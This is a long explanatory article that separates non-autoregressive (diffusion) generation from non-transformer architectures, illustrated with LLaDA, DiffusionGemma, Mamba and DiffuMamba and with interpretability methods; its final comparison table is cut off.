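# Non-autoregressive generation and non-transformer architecture: two different changes to a language model

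## What "autoregressive" and "transformer" each describe

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token, and a sampling rule then picks one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating this step many times.

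An "autoregressive" model produces text one token at a time, conditioning each on the tokens already produced. "Transformer" describes the network that computes the token probabilities, a stack of layers in which a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. Most current language models are both, and ICLR Blogposts' *dLLM*, an introduction to the alternatives, calls the combination a "time-tested recipe". The two are separate choices, however, because some published models use an ordinary transformer to generate text non-autoregressively, and others generate text from left to right using a network without attention.

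The distinction matters for interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because most of the field's well-known findings come from models that are both autoregressive and transformers. In a model with only one of these properties, some findings may still hold and others may not. Telling which will hold requires knowing which property each finding depends on.

### Autoregressive generation

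The chain rule of probability turns the probability of a whole sequence into a product of smaller predictions. For a sequence of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it reads

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Take the sentence "Rain fell all night" and treat each word as one token:

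$$p(\text{Rain})\times p(\text{fell}\mid\text{Rain})\times p(\text{all}\mid\text{Rain fell})\times p(\text{night}\mid\text{Rain fell all}).$$

If a model gives these four factors the (invented) values 0.01, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.6, the sentence as a whole has probability 0.00006.

To write "Rain fell all night", the program runs the network four times. On the first run, the network receives only a start-of-text marker and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the sampler draws "Rain". The program adds each drawn token to the input for all later runs. With "Rain" in the input, the sampler draws "fell" on the second run. It draws "all" after "Rain fell", and "night" after "Rain fell all".

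*Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of this procedure. The time to produce an answer grows in proportion to its length, and the model cannot revise a token once the sampler has drawn it. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a server handling only one or a few requests also spends far more time moving the model's weights and stored context out of memory than doing arithmetic, so much of the processor sits idle.

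Training avoids this bottleneck because the developer already has the complete sentence. A transformer can make all four predictions in a single pass, and each can be compared with the true next word. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026) attributes much of the success of large language models to this combination of sequential generation and parallel training.

The chain rule holds for any order of the tokens. One could start with $p(\text{night})$, multiply by $p(\text{fell}\mid\text{night})$ and continue through the other two words. A four-word sentence has 24 possible orders, and the exact probabilities multiply to the same number in each. Left to right is a convention, though one that suits language well. An any-order autoregressive model can predict the tokens one at a time in any of these orders. Without the qualifier "any-order", "autoregressive" means left to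 right.

The formula doesn't specify what kind of model computes the factors. A table of word counts could compute them, though poorly, and recurrent neural networks did so for years before the transformer existed.

### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its network dropped the recurrence that earlier translation systems relied on and used only attention to move information between positions. The numbers below come from the paper's base model, which is tiny by present standards, but large language models still use the same parts.

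The network first looks up each token in a learned table to get a vector, called its embedding. In the base model, each embedding has 512 entries. Attention on its own does not depend on word order, so the network also adds to each embedding a vector that encodes the token's position. "Rain fell all night" enters the first layer as four vectors.

Each of these vectors then travels up through the stack. A layer has two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network, and each computes an update and adds it to the vector $h$ that it received:

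$$h\leftarrow h+\text{Attention}(h),\qquad h\leftarrow h+\text{FFN}(h).$$

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every sublayer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a result that layer 2 writes can serve layer 20 directly. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Vaswani and colleagues rescaled the vector after every addition; most later models rescale only the copy that enters the sublayer, which leaves the stream itself a plain sum.)

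Attention is the sublayer in which positions exchange information. From its own vector, each position computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three learned matrices. The query of position $i$ and the key of position $j$ determine how much $i$ takes from $j$. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives the formula that Vaswani and colleagues wrote down:

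$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains one score for every pair of positions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to one. The output at position $i$ is the average of all the values, weighted by row $i$ of the softmax. Every layer of the base model runs eight of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and with keys of 64 entries.

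The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It expands the vector from 512 to 2,048 entries, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. In a layer with one attention sublayer, it has twice as many weights as the attention does. Many recent models replace it with a "mixture of experts", a large set of alternative feed-forward networks, and send each token through only a few of them. This is why Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion parameters but activates only 3.8 billion for each token. Using a mixture of experts doesn't change how a model generates text or how information moves between positions.

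After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

A sequence mixer is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. Here, a transformer means a stack of layers whose sequence mixer is softmax attention, alternating with feed-forward networks that process each position separately.

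### The causal mask

The attention formula lets every position use information from every other position. This would defeat the purpose of parallel training on next-word prediction. The vector at the position of "all" is used to predict "night", which is the next word in the same input, so a network with access to that word would learn to copy the answer.

The causal mask prevents this. It is the rule that a position may receive information only from itself and from earlier positions. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023), a tutorial, expresses the rule as a matrix $M$. For four tokens,

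$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-\infty&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&0&-\infty\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V.$$

Each row corresponds to the position that attends, and each column to a position it attends to. Adding zero leaves a score unchanged. Adding minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero after the softmax, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero.

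Suppose the position of "all", the third row, has scores of 2, 1, 0 and 3 for the four words. Without the mask, its weights are about 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.64, so most of its input comes from "night". With the mask, the weight on "night" is 0 and the other three increase proportionally to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the total is still 1.

The mask also saves computation during generation. Because "Rain" can't attend to anything on its right, its keys and values stay the same however the sentence continues, so the program can store them in a key-value cache (KV cache) and reuse them. With bidirectional attention, where every position can attend to every other, a new word can change the vectors at all positions, which makes the cached keys and values outdated.

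### Diffusion models and recurrent models

A diffusion language model starts from a full-length draft of noise and improves it over several passes of the network. In a masked diffusion language model, the noise consists of placeholders called mask tokens. At each denoising step, the network predicts a token for every masked position at once, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions masked for later steps. Developers train the network to restore randomly chosen tokens that have been hidden in real text. BERT, a Google model from 2018, was trained similarly, but with a fixed share of the tokens hidden. According to ICLR Blogposts, diffusion training instead varies the share across the whole range, which prepares the network to start with nothing but masks. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens from the vocabulary instead of masks, and some researchers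 add numerical noise to the embedding vectors. Dieleman, who works at DeepMind, sees this last approach making a comeback in 2026.

A recurrent model processes a sequence in order and keeps a fixed-size summary, its state, which it updates at every token. Information from the first word can reach the hundredth only if every update in between preserves it, whereas an attention layer connects the two positions directly. In exchange, the recurrent model does the same amount of computation for each new token and needs no cache that grows with the text. Older recurrent networks were slow to train because each state had to be computed after the one before it. State-space models restrict the update to a linear form that processors can compute for many positions in parallel. Mamba is the best-known family of these models. RWKV, an open-source family of recurrent language models, grew out of a related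 idea, attention without the softmax. Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones.

### Two choices, four combinations

Setting the generation method against the sequence mixer gives a grid with four cells, and published models occupy all of them.

| | Softmax attention (transformer) | Recurrent or state-space mixer |
|---|---|---|
| **Autoregressive, left to right** | GPT-style models, among them Gemma 4 and Qwen3 | Mamba, RWKV |
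| **Non-autoregressive, by denoising** | LLaDA, Dream, DiffusionGemma | DiffuMamba |

The lower left cell, which holds diffusion models built on transformers, surprises people most often because diffusion sounds like a replacement for the transformer. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on what they call a "vanilla Transformer". Its design closely follows Meta's LLaMA3 8B, with a few adjustments and no causal mask. In *Dream 7B*, Ye and colleagues (2025) reused the model configuration of Qwen2.5-7B, an existing autoregressive transformer.

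DiffusionGemma is a stronger example. Its developers started from the finished weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B and trained them further to denoise blocks of 256 tokens. They also added a small module, with 7.8 million parameters, that feeds the previous step's predictions back into the network. The Gemma weights could not denoise text before this training, so changing a transformer's generation method can require further training. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, one can still load the new weights into the original Gemma architecture and generate text from left to right. The benchmark scores in that mode fall between those of DiffusionGemma's diffusion mode and those of the original Gemma 4. The same weights therefore belong in two cells of the grid, depending on the program that runs them.

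The word "architecture" partly obscures this distinction. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use it for the entire computation at run time, including the repeated denoising steps. In that sense, DiffusionGemma's architecture differs a good deal from Gemma's. They also note that the base transformer architecture is identical in the two models. Both statements are correct, but only the base network determines the column in the grid.

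Mamba and RWKV, in the upper right cell, keep the chain rule and the word-by-word loop but replace attention. Hybrids such as NVIDIA's autoregressive Nemotron-H, which combines Mamba layers with some attention layers, fall on the line between the columns. The lower right cell was the last to be filled. *DiffuMamba* (Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2025) states that all diffusion language models at the time relied on transformer networks, and presents one built on Mamba layers instead, along with a hybrid that has one attention layer for every four Mamba layers. The largest models in the paper have 1.3 billion parameters, which is enough for a controlled comparison, but no model in this cell matches the size of those in the left-hand column.

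Several of these names now cover a series of releases. LLaDA has branched the most:

- Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, released versions with 16 and 100 billion parameters in December 2025, both converted from autoregressive models.
- Researchers at Renmin University and ByteDance followed in June 2026 with iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, as reported in The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*.
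- Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA MoE v2*, presented a mixture-of-experts model in August 2026, with 30 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active per token. They trained it from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens.

DiffusionGemma dates from June 2026. Dream 7B, from 2025, is older than most of the other models in its cell, but it is still useful for research because it has a close autoregressive counterpart.

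The grid is harder to fill in for closed commercial models. In September 2026, CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* described OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that neither offer their models for download nor disclose the data and techniques behind them. The usual placement of GPT and Claude in the upper left cell is therefore based on older publications, general descriptions and how the products behave. It is very probably right about the generation method, since Engels and colleagues, who work at a competing laboratory, also describe most current frontier systems as autoregressive. The sequence mixer is less certain, because a hybrid that writes from left to right would look much the same to a customer as a pure transformer.

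Some companies advertise the generation method. Inception Labs sells Mercury 2, released in February 2026, as a diffusion model that refines several blocks of text simultaneously, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. That label identifies the model's row in the grid (its generation method) but not its column (its architecture).

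The line between the rows is not sharp either. Many diffusion models divide a long answer into blocks and finish denoising one block before starting the next. Bertolani and colleagues describe this method, block diffusion, as autoregressive across blocks and diffusion-based within them. DiffusionGemma works this way. It can replace tokens it accepted earlier in the current block of 256 tokens, but it cannot change previous blocks. It belongs in the lower row because it predicts and revises many tokens per step. The distinction would disappear with blocks of one token, and Bie and colleagues treat an ordinary autoregressive model as block diffusion with a block size of 1.

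### The attention mask is a third choice

The grid does not show the attention mask. GPT-style models have a causal mask and LLaDA has none, so moving from the upper left cell to the lower left normally changes both how the model generates text and which positions can attend to which. If a researcher finds an internal pattern in a GPT-style model but not in LLaDA, that comparison alone is not enough to determine which change is responsible.

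A model can be a transformer without having a causal mask. The original transformer had an encoder that processed the source sentence with unmasked attention and a decoder that used a causal mask and wrote the translation one token at a time. GPT-style models keep only the decoder.

Autoregressive generation does not strictly require the mask either. Under the chain rule, each prediction can use only the tokens already produced, but those tokens can attend to one another in both directions. A model could run unmasked attention over "Rain fell all", predict "night", and then repeat the whole computation on the longer text. This would still be autoregressive, but it would be wasteful because it gives up the KV cache and the parallel training described above. Translation systems with an unmasked encoder limit unmasked attention to the input, which is complete before writing begins and so needs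 to be encoded only once.

DiffusionGemma uses both causal and bidirectional attention with one set of weights. It applies causal attention to the prompt and finished blocks, so it can store their keys and values. Within the block it is denoising, it uses bidirectional attention. Its developers describe this as the reverse of encoder-decoder models such as T5 and BART, which encode the context with bidirectional attention and generate text with causal attention.

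Recurrent models have no attention matrix to mask, so the direction of the recurrence determines which positions each state can use. A left-to-right recurrence is causal because the state at a given position contains nothing from later positions. A denoiser has to use words on both sides of a gap, so Singh and colleagues ran two Mamba layers over each sequence, one forward and one backward, and added the results.

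| Model | How it generates | Sequence mixer | What a position can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style models | Left to right | Softmax attention | Earlier positions |
| Original transformer, T5, BART | Left to right | Softmax attention | In the input, everything; in the output, the input and earlier output |
| LLaDA | Denoising | Softmax attention | Everything |
| DiffusionGemma | Denoising within blocks, blocks left to right | Softmax attention | In finished text, earlier positions; in the current block, the whole block and all finished text |
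| Mamba | Left to right | State-space recurrence | Earlier positions, through the state |
| DiffuMamba | Denoising | State-space recurrence, run in both directions | Everything, through two states |

Developers who convert an autoregressive model into a diffusion model have to change its attention mask, and they have done this in different ways. Bie and colleagues report that Dream's attention changed gradually from causal to bidirectional during training, while RND1's changed at once. For their own model, LLaDA2.0, they widened the block within which positions can attend to each other from 1 token to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096, and later shrank it to reduce the computation needed for generation. They warn that an abrupt change of objective often makes training unstable and degrades the knowledge the model acquired earlier. All of these conversions change both the training objective and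 the mask, so none of them isolates the effect of either.

### Terms from interpretability

Attention weights are easy to extract and plot, so researchers studied them early, but they are weak evidence by themselves. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, Aditya Singh (2026) cautions that patterns of attention weights do not reliably identify the algorithm a model carries out. Researchers have developed concepts and methods that go further, five of which recur in work on diffusion and recurrent models.

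A *circuit* is a small set of model components and connections that accounts for one behaviour, such as completing a name that appeared earlier in the text. The components may be attention heads, feed-forward layers or single neurons. To support a claim to have found a circuit, researchers usually show that the behaviour continues when they disable the rest of the network and breaks down when they disable the circuit.

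An *induction head* is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie" and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. In the standard account, the induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that has marked "Curie" as the token after "Marie", and the two heads form a circuit.

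*Activation patching* tests what an internal activation causes. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. Researchers call the method causal tracing when they use it to locate stored facts.

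The *logit lens* applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. This gives the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The method assumes that intermediate vectors use roughly the same coordinates as final ones, which holds better in some models and layers than in others.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The penalty for using many directions pushes each one towards a single meaning, such as "text in French" or "the name of a city". Researchers call these directions features and label each one by looking at the passages on which it is most active.

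## How the two labels come to be confused

Writers on AI sometimes present diffusion language models as a replacement for the transformer. *Learning About Text Diffusion Models* (Rodriguez, 2026), an article in the newsletter TheSequence, has the subtitle "One of the most credible alternatives to transformers." Its opening paragraphs, however, contrast diffusion models with autoregressive generation. Rodriguez describes how GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA write from left to right, and how an early error stays in the text and leads to further errors. He also criticizes causal attention, but that is a matter of the attention mask, and LLaDA is a transformer without a causal mask.

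The programmer Simon Willison made a similar mistake a year earlier. In *Gemini Diffusion*, a blog post published the day after Google announced the experimental model of that name, Willison (2025) wrote that the model used diffusion "in place of transformers". Google's description, which he quoted, contrasted diffusion only with autoregressive generation. A Hacker News user replied that "Diffusion isn't in place of transformers, it's in place of autoregression", and Willison added the correction to his post. The user knew that earlier diffusion models such as Mercury were transformers without a causal mask, but could only suspect that Gemini Diffusion was too.

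In another online discussion of Gemini Diffusion, a commenter wrote that diffusion models are not transformers, then withdrew the claim. The commenter had been thinking of the convolutional networks used in image generators, and concluded that a model is a diffusion model because of its training objective, not its architecture.

The trade press has made the mistake too. When Inception Labs released Mercury 2, The Decoder wrote that it "replaces the standard transformer architecture with a diffusion-based approach". But Inception's earlier paper, *Mercury* (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025), states that the first Mercury models are transformers and that this choice is "orthogonal" to diffusion. It explains that diffusion determines the training and generation algorithms, and that the network could equally be recurrent. Image diffusion models, similarly, can use either a transformer or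 a U-Net, which is a convolutional network. The researchers chose the transformer because efficient low-level code for it already existed and because it made training settings easier to find.

Their report covers two coding models from 2025, so it does not establish which architecture Mercury 2 uses. A few months after its Mercury 2 article, The Decoder accurately described DiffusionGemma as a model that "swaps only the generation method".

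Other statements are true but easy to misread. According to AIM Research's *Diffusion Models Enter the Large Language Arena as Inception Labs Unveils Mercury*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng responded to the first Mercury release by saying that "Transformers have dominated LLM text generation, and generate tokens sequentially". That was a fair description of the leading products, but a newcomer could take it to mean that transformers inherently generate tokens sequentially.

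### State-space models counted as non-autoregressive

The converse mistake is to assume that a model without attention no longer writes from left to right. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam, 2026), a survey of models for programming code, groups diffusion models, state-space models and "code world models" as "non-autoregressive paradigms", and counts Mamba among the state-space models.

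Of these, only diffusion is a method of generation. A code world model learns to predict how running a piece of code changes the program's variables, so what sets it apart is what it learns to predict. A state-space model is a sequence mixer. Maharaj and colleagues give its equations in simplified form as

$$h_{t+1}=Ah_t+Bx_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input at position $t$, $h_t$ is the state, $y_t$ is the output, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices. The equations describe how information moves forward along a sequence, whatever the source of the inputs. If the program draws each token from the model's latest prediction and feeds it back in as the next input, the model is autoregressive. Mamba writes this way, and its developers evaluated it on "standard autoregressive language modeling", a phrase from their paper that appears in HackerNoon's *mamba a new player in language modeling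 outperforms big names*.

Much of the evidence against Maharaj and colleagues' grouping comes from their own paper. They observe that most state-space models for code have been either autoregressive or "encoder-style". An encoder turns finished code into vectors, for example to search it or find vulnerabilities, and doesn't generate any code. They also discuss state-space models in non-autoregressive generation separately, where researchers build state-space layers into a diffusion model, so far mostly for time series. They would not need to discuss this combination separately if state-space models were already non-autoregressive.

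Their list of the weaknesses of autoregressive models may explain the grouping. It includes the inability to revise earlier tokens, the computation required for self-attention, which grows with the square of the text's length, and a poor grasp of what code does when it runs. Only the inability to revise comes from autoregressive generation. The quadratic growth in computation comes from attention, and LLaDA has it too, in every denoising step. Mamba avoids that growth but still cannot revise earlier tokens. Anyone who treats all these weaknesses as one "autoregressive" problem will tend to see a model that fixes any of them as non-autoregressive.

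### Two senses of "architecture"

"Architecture" in the narrow sense means the network's layers, their connections and the sequence mixer. Khanna and colleagues use this sense when they call the architecture independent of diffusion. In the wide sense, it covers everything the computer does between receiving a prompt and returning an answer, including the loop that runs the network repeatedly.

Engels and colleagues adopt the wide sense in a footnote. It suits their purpose because they want to know how much computation DiffusionGemma performs between states that a person can read, which depends on the denoising loop as well as the network. Other publications use the wide sense without such a footnote. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures for language models, includes diffusion models and calls them a "competitive architecture", although its main example, LLaDA,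 is a transformer.

The meaning of "architecture" can also shift within a single paper. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) attributes certain planning failures to "autoregressive architectures" in its abstract, where the word refers to a way of generating text. An appendix describes Mamba as a "recurrent state-space architecture", where it refers to a kind of network.

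Diffusion is a new architecture in the wide sense of the word, and the transformer is the standard architecture in the narrow sense. A reader who takes "architecture" to mean the same thing in both statements may wrongly conclude that diffusion replaces the transformer.

### Why GPT-style models hide the difference

For years, most people who used a language model had no reason to distinguish autoregressive generation from the transformer architecture. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and GPT models became known for writing one token after another. The pairing also has technical advantages. It allows parallel training, and Dieleman points out that autoregression turns every step into the same task, so one set of parameters can serve every position.

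*Venturing into Uncharted Waters* (2024), a survey of Mamba, lists BERT alongside GPT among the language models built on the transformer. But people mainly used BERT to analyse text, so it did little to show the public that a transformer could write differently from GPT.

The usual names for families of transformers also combine several properties. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, sorts the models into encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder. Encoder-only models such as BERT use bidirectional attention and are good at understanding text. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 use causal attention and generate text autoregressively. The term "decoder-only" therefore covers the sequence mixer, the mask and the generation method together. LLaDA fits neither description because it uses bidirectional attention,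 like BERT, but is built to generate text.

Palikhe and colleagues also group autoregressive generation and transformer architecture together when they discuss interpretability. They call mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations, "particularly well-suited" to decoder-only models. They attribute this to the "autoregressive architecture with causal self-attention", which makes information flow from left to right and lets researchers trace how earlier tokens influence later predictions.

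This explanation involves both the generation method and the mask, and the survey's examples cannot separate their effects. Under mechanistic interpretability, its overview table lists ROME, which edits a stored fact after causal tracing has located it, and ACDC, which searches for circuits automatically. The table gives a version of GPT-2 as the model for both, and GPT-2 is a transformer with a causal mask that generates text from left to right. Palikhe and colleagues also describe weaknesses in both methods. ACDC, for example, can miss parts of a known circuit, and its results depend heavily on its settings, so a model that is well suited to a method has not necessarily been explained by it.

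The argument about tracing depends mainly on the mask, which leaves a researcher fewer possible routes to check because later tokens cannot affect earlier positions. The generation loop is not involved when the researcher runs the network once on a fixed prompt, as in a typical activation-patching experiment. The loop could still matter indirectly, because training the network to predict the next token has shaped its weights.

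### Older models that separate the labels

Before the transformer, the leading machine translation systems were recurrent networks, which generated text autoregressively. After reading "Rain fell all", a recurrent language model predicts "night" from its state, and the program feeds "night" back in to update the state for the next prediction. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which replaced the recurrence but still generated text autoregressively.

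In the same year, Jiatao Gu, James Bradbury and colleagues made the complementary change in *Non-autoregressive neural machine translation* (2017), which kept the transformer but predicted the words of the translation in parallel. Non-autoregressive transformers are therefore almost as old as the transformer itself. Mamba returns to an older arrangement by combining a recurrent state with left-to-right generation.

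### Two faulty inferences

The diffusion models LLaDA, Dream and DiffusionGemma all have attention layers, so researchers can extract their attention weights, disable individual heads and patch activations, much as in GPT-2. Engels and colleagues used the logit lens, a method developed on autoregressive transformers, to study what DiffusionGemma passes from one denoising step to the next. People who confuse the two labels may think that diffusion replaces the transformer, and conclude that work on induction heads or attention patterns will apply only to older models.

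The methods may still give different results. Without a causal mask, a head can attend to later positions, and over several denoising steps a later token can influence an earlier one. These are good reasons to repeat old experiments on diffusion models. But they concern the mask and the generation method, and would apply even if every attention layer kept the same design.

The other faulty inference is that Mamba avoids the limits of left-to-right generation because it is not a transformer. Trainin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that requires finding a path through a star-shaped graph. For example, two arms might lead out from vertex 7, one through 12 and 3 to 20, and the other through 5 and 16 to 9. The model receives the list of connections, the start (7) and the goal (9), and has to write the path 7, 5, 16, 9.

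The difficult part is choosing between 12 and 5, which are both neighbours of 7. The model has to trace the whole arm to determine which one leads to 9. Working backwards is easy, because 9 connects only to 16, 16 leads back to 5, and 5 leads back to 7. An autoregressive model has to choose before it has written anything that would help. A masked diffusion model can fill in the end of the path first, and Trainin and colleagues observed that theirs did.

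The researchers compared how many training examples each model needed to solve the puzzle reliably, up to 50 million. As the graphs grew, the number rose much faster for an autoregressive transformer than for a diffusion model with nearly the same network. The two models differed in both their masks and how they generated text, so either difference could have caused this result. A further test suggests that the cause was the order of writing. When the researchers asked for the path in reverse, the autoregressive transformer needed about as many examples as the diffusion model.

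Trainin and colleagues then trained an autoregressive Mamba model on the same data. It learned more smoothly than the autoregressive transformer, and its internal vectors reflected each vertex's distance from the centre more strongly in many layers. Changing the mixer therefore affected how the model represented the graph. But the diffusion model still needed substantially fewer examples than Mamba as the graphs became more complex, because Mamba had to choose an arm before writing the rest of the path. Trainin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which both transformers and state-space models guessed at random at the junction but succeeded when the path ran backwards.

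Writing left to right makes the puzzle harder to learn, but not impossible. Later studies found ways to train autoregressive models on it, and Trainin and colleagues' autoregressive transformers exceeded 95 per cent accuracy in most settings when given enough examples. Developers can also train a model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer.

Diffusion models face part of the same limit when they generate output in blocks. When Trainin and colleagues made their diffusion model finish the first five vertices of a path before starting on the last five, it filled in the first block from left to right. It worked mostly backwards only in the second block, which included the goal. To work this way, a Mamba model would need a different training objective, a different sampling procedure and a way to use later tokens. Singh and colleagues gave DiffuMamba the last of these by running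 its layers in both directions.

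## How a transformer generates text by filling in masks

LLaDA is a straightforward example of a transformer that generates text by denoising. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. It has no causal mask, and the mask tokens it fills in are unrelated to one.

### Training on text with gaps

To make a training example, the program takes a complete text, draws a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with the mask token with probability $t$, independently of the others. At a rate of 0.1 most of the text is still readable, and at 0.95 almost nothing is left. The transformer receives the masked text and predicts all the missing tokens in one pass. Because attention runs in both directions, each prediction can use tokens on both sides of the gap.

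The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in G}-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde{x})\right].$$

Here $x_i$ is token $i$ of the original text, $\tilde{x}$ is the copy with some tokens masked, and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. $G$ is the set of masked positions, which are the only ones that contribute to the training objective. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts, masking rates and random choices of which tokens to mask.

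Suppose the text is "Rain fell all night", the rate is 0.5, and the program happens to hide "fell" and "night". If the network gives these two words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, their negative logarithms are about 1.61 and 0.69. The sum is 2.30, and dividing by 0.5 gives a loss of 4.6 for this example.

The factor $1/t$ compensates for differences in the number of gaps. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 100 gaps at a masking rate of 0.1 and about 900 at a rate of 0.9. Without the factor, heavily masked texts would dominate training because they contain more gaps. The factor also makes the average loss an upper bound on the text's negative log-likelihood, which autoregressive training minimizes directly.

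BERT's training, which hides a fixed share of the tokens, has no such guarantee. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues showed in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) that the diffusion loss is a weighted average of BERT-style losses at different masking rates. The diffusion loss can also be rewritten as the loss of an any-order autoregressive model.

A GPT-style model can compute the exact probability of a given text in one pass, but LLaDA has to estimate its bound by averaging over many random maskings. Nie and colleagues needed more than 1,000 samples for a stable estimate with the formula above, but only 128 with an equivalent version that hides an exact number of tokens each time.

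LLaDA became a chat model through further training on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, with mask tokens only in the responses. Short responses were padded with end-of-text tokens, which the model also learned to predict. LLaDA can therefore give an answer shorter than the space available by filling the rest with end-of-text tokens, which the program deletes afterwards.

### Six tokens in three steps

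To generate an answer, the program puts a chosen number of mask tokens after the prompt. At each denoising step, the network predicts every masked token, and the program keeps some predictions and turns the others back into masks. When the masking rate falls from $t$ to $s$, the program remasks a fraction $s/t$ of the new predictions on average.

In theory the program should choose at random which predictions to mask again, to match the random masking in training. Nie and colleagues got better results from "low-confidence remasking", which keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 52.3 to 64.7 per cent.

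For example, a model might answer the prompt "How was the weather in Oslo?" with six tokens in three steps. The masking rate falls from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3 and 0, so the model fills in two more tokens at each step. In the table, ▢ is a mask token, each word counts as one token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Step | Predictions for the masked positions | Text after the step |
|---|---|---|
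| 1 | Rain 0.50, was 0.30, heavy 0.20, today 0.25, in 0.60, Oslo 0.80 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ in Oslo |
| 2 | Rain 0.70, fell 0.55, all 0.40, day 0.35 | Rain fell ▢ ▢ in Oslo |
| 3 | all 0.75, night 0.65 | Rain fell all night in Oslo |

The network fills in the end of the sentence first here because the prompt makes "in Oslo" easy to guess. It discards its first guess for the second position, "was", after step 1, and with more context in the next step, it predicts "fell".

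Once LLaDA has kept a token, such as "Oslo", it can't replace it, just as a GPT-style model can't replace a word it has written, though LLaDA has more freedom in the order in which it fills positions. Nie and colleagues' procedure assigns a confidence of 1 to every filled position, so none of them can become a mask again. Sahoo and colleagues likewise copy visible tokens unchanged from step to step. LLaDA's procedure therefore doesn't fit the description in *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) of diffusion models as able to change the whole sequence throughout generation.

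### Filling several gaps at once

The drawback of predicting several words in one pass is that the program chooses each word independently of the others, because the network gives a separate set of probabilities for each gap.

Consider the text "Rain fell ▢ ▢ in Oslo" again. Suppose the only plausible pairs are "all night", with probability 0.4, and "very heavily" and "quite heavily", with 0.3 each. The most likely word for the first gap alone is "all", at 0.4, and the most likely word for the second is "heavily", at 0.6. Filling both gaps with these words gives "Rain fell all heavily in Oslo", which matches none of the plausible pairs. If the program instead keeps only "heavily" and runs the network again, the network can then predict "very" or "quite" for the first gap.

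Jin and colleagues consider this one of the two central problems of current diffusion language models. Using more steps reduces the problem because the model fills in fewer words at a time, but each step requires another pass through the network. The accuracy of LLaDA's base model on mathematics and programming problems improved as the number of steps approached the number of tokens. For benchmarks with written answers, Nie and colleagues used as many steps as tokens, 1,024 of each for the base model. LLaDA's published scores on those tasks therefore required at least as many passes as an autoregressive model would need.

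### What differs from a GPT-style transformer

Four things change between a GPT-style transformer and LLaDA:

| | GPT-style transformer | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Causal | None; every position can attend to every other |
| Training objective | Predict the next token at each position | Restore the masked tokens, with weight $1/t$ |
| Sampling loop | Add one token at the right-hand end per pass | Fill one or more positions anywhere in a full-length draft per pass |
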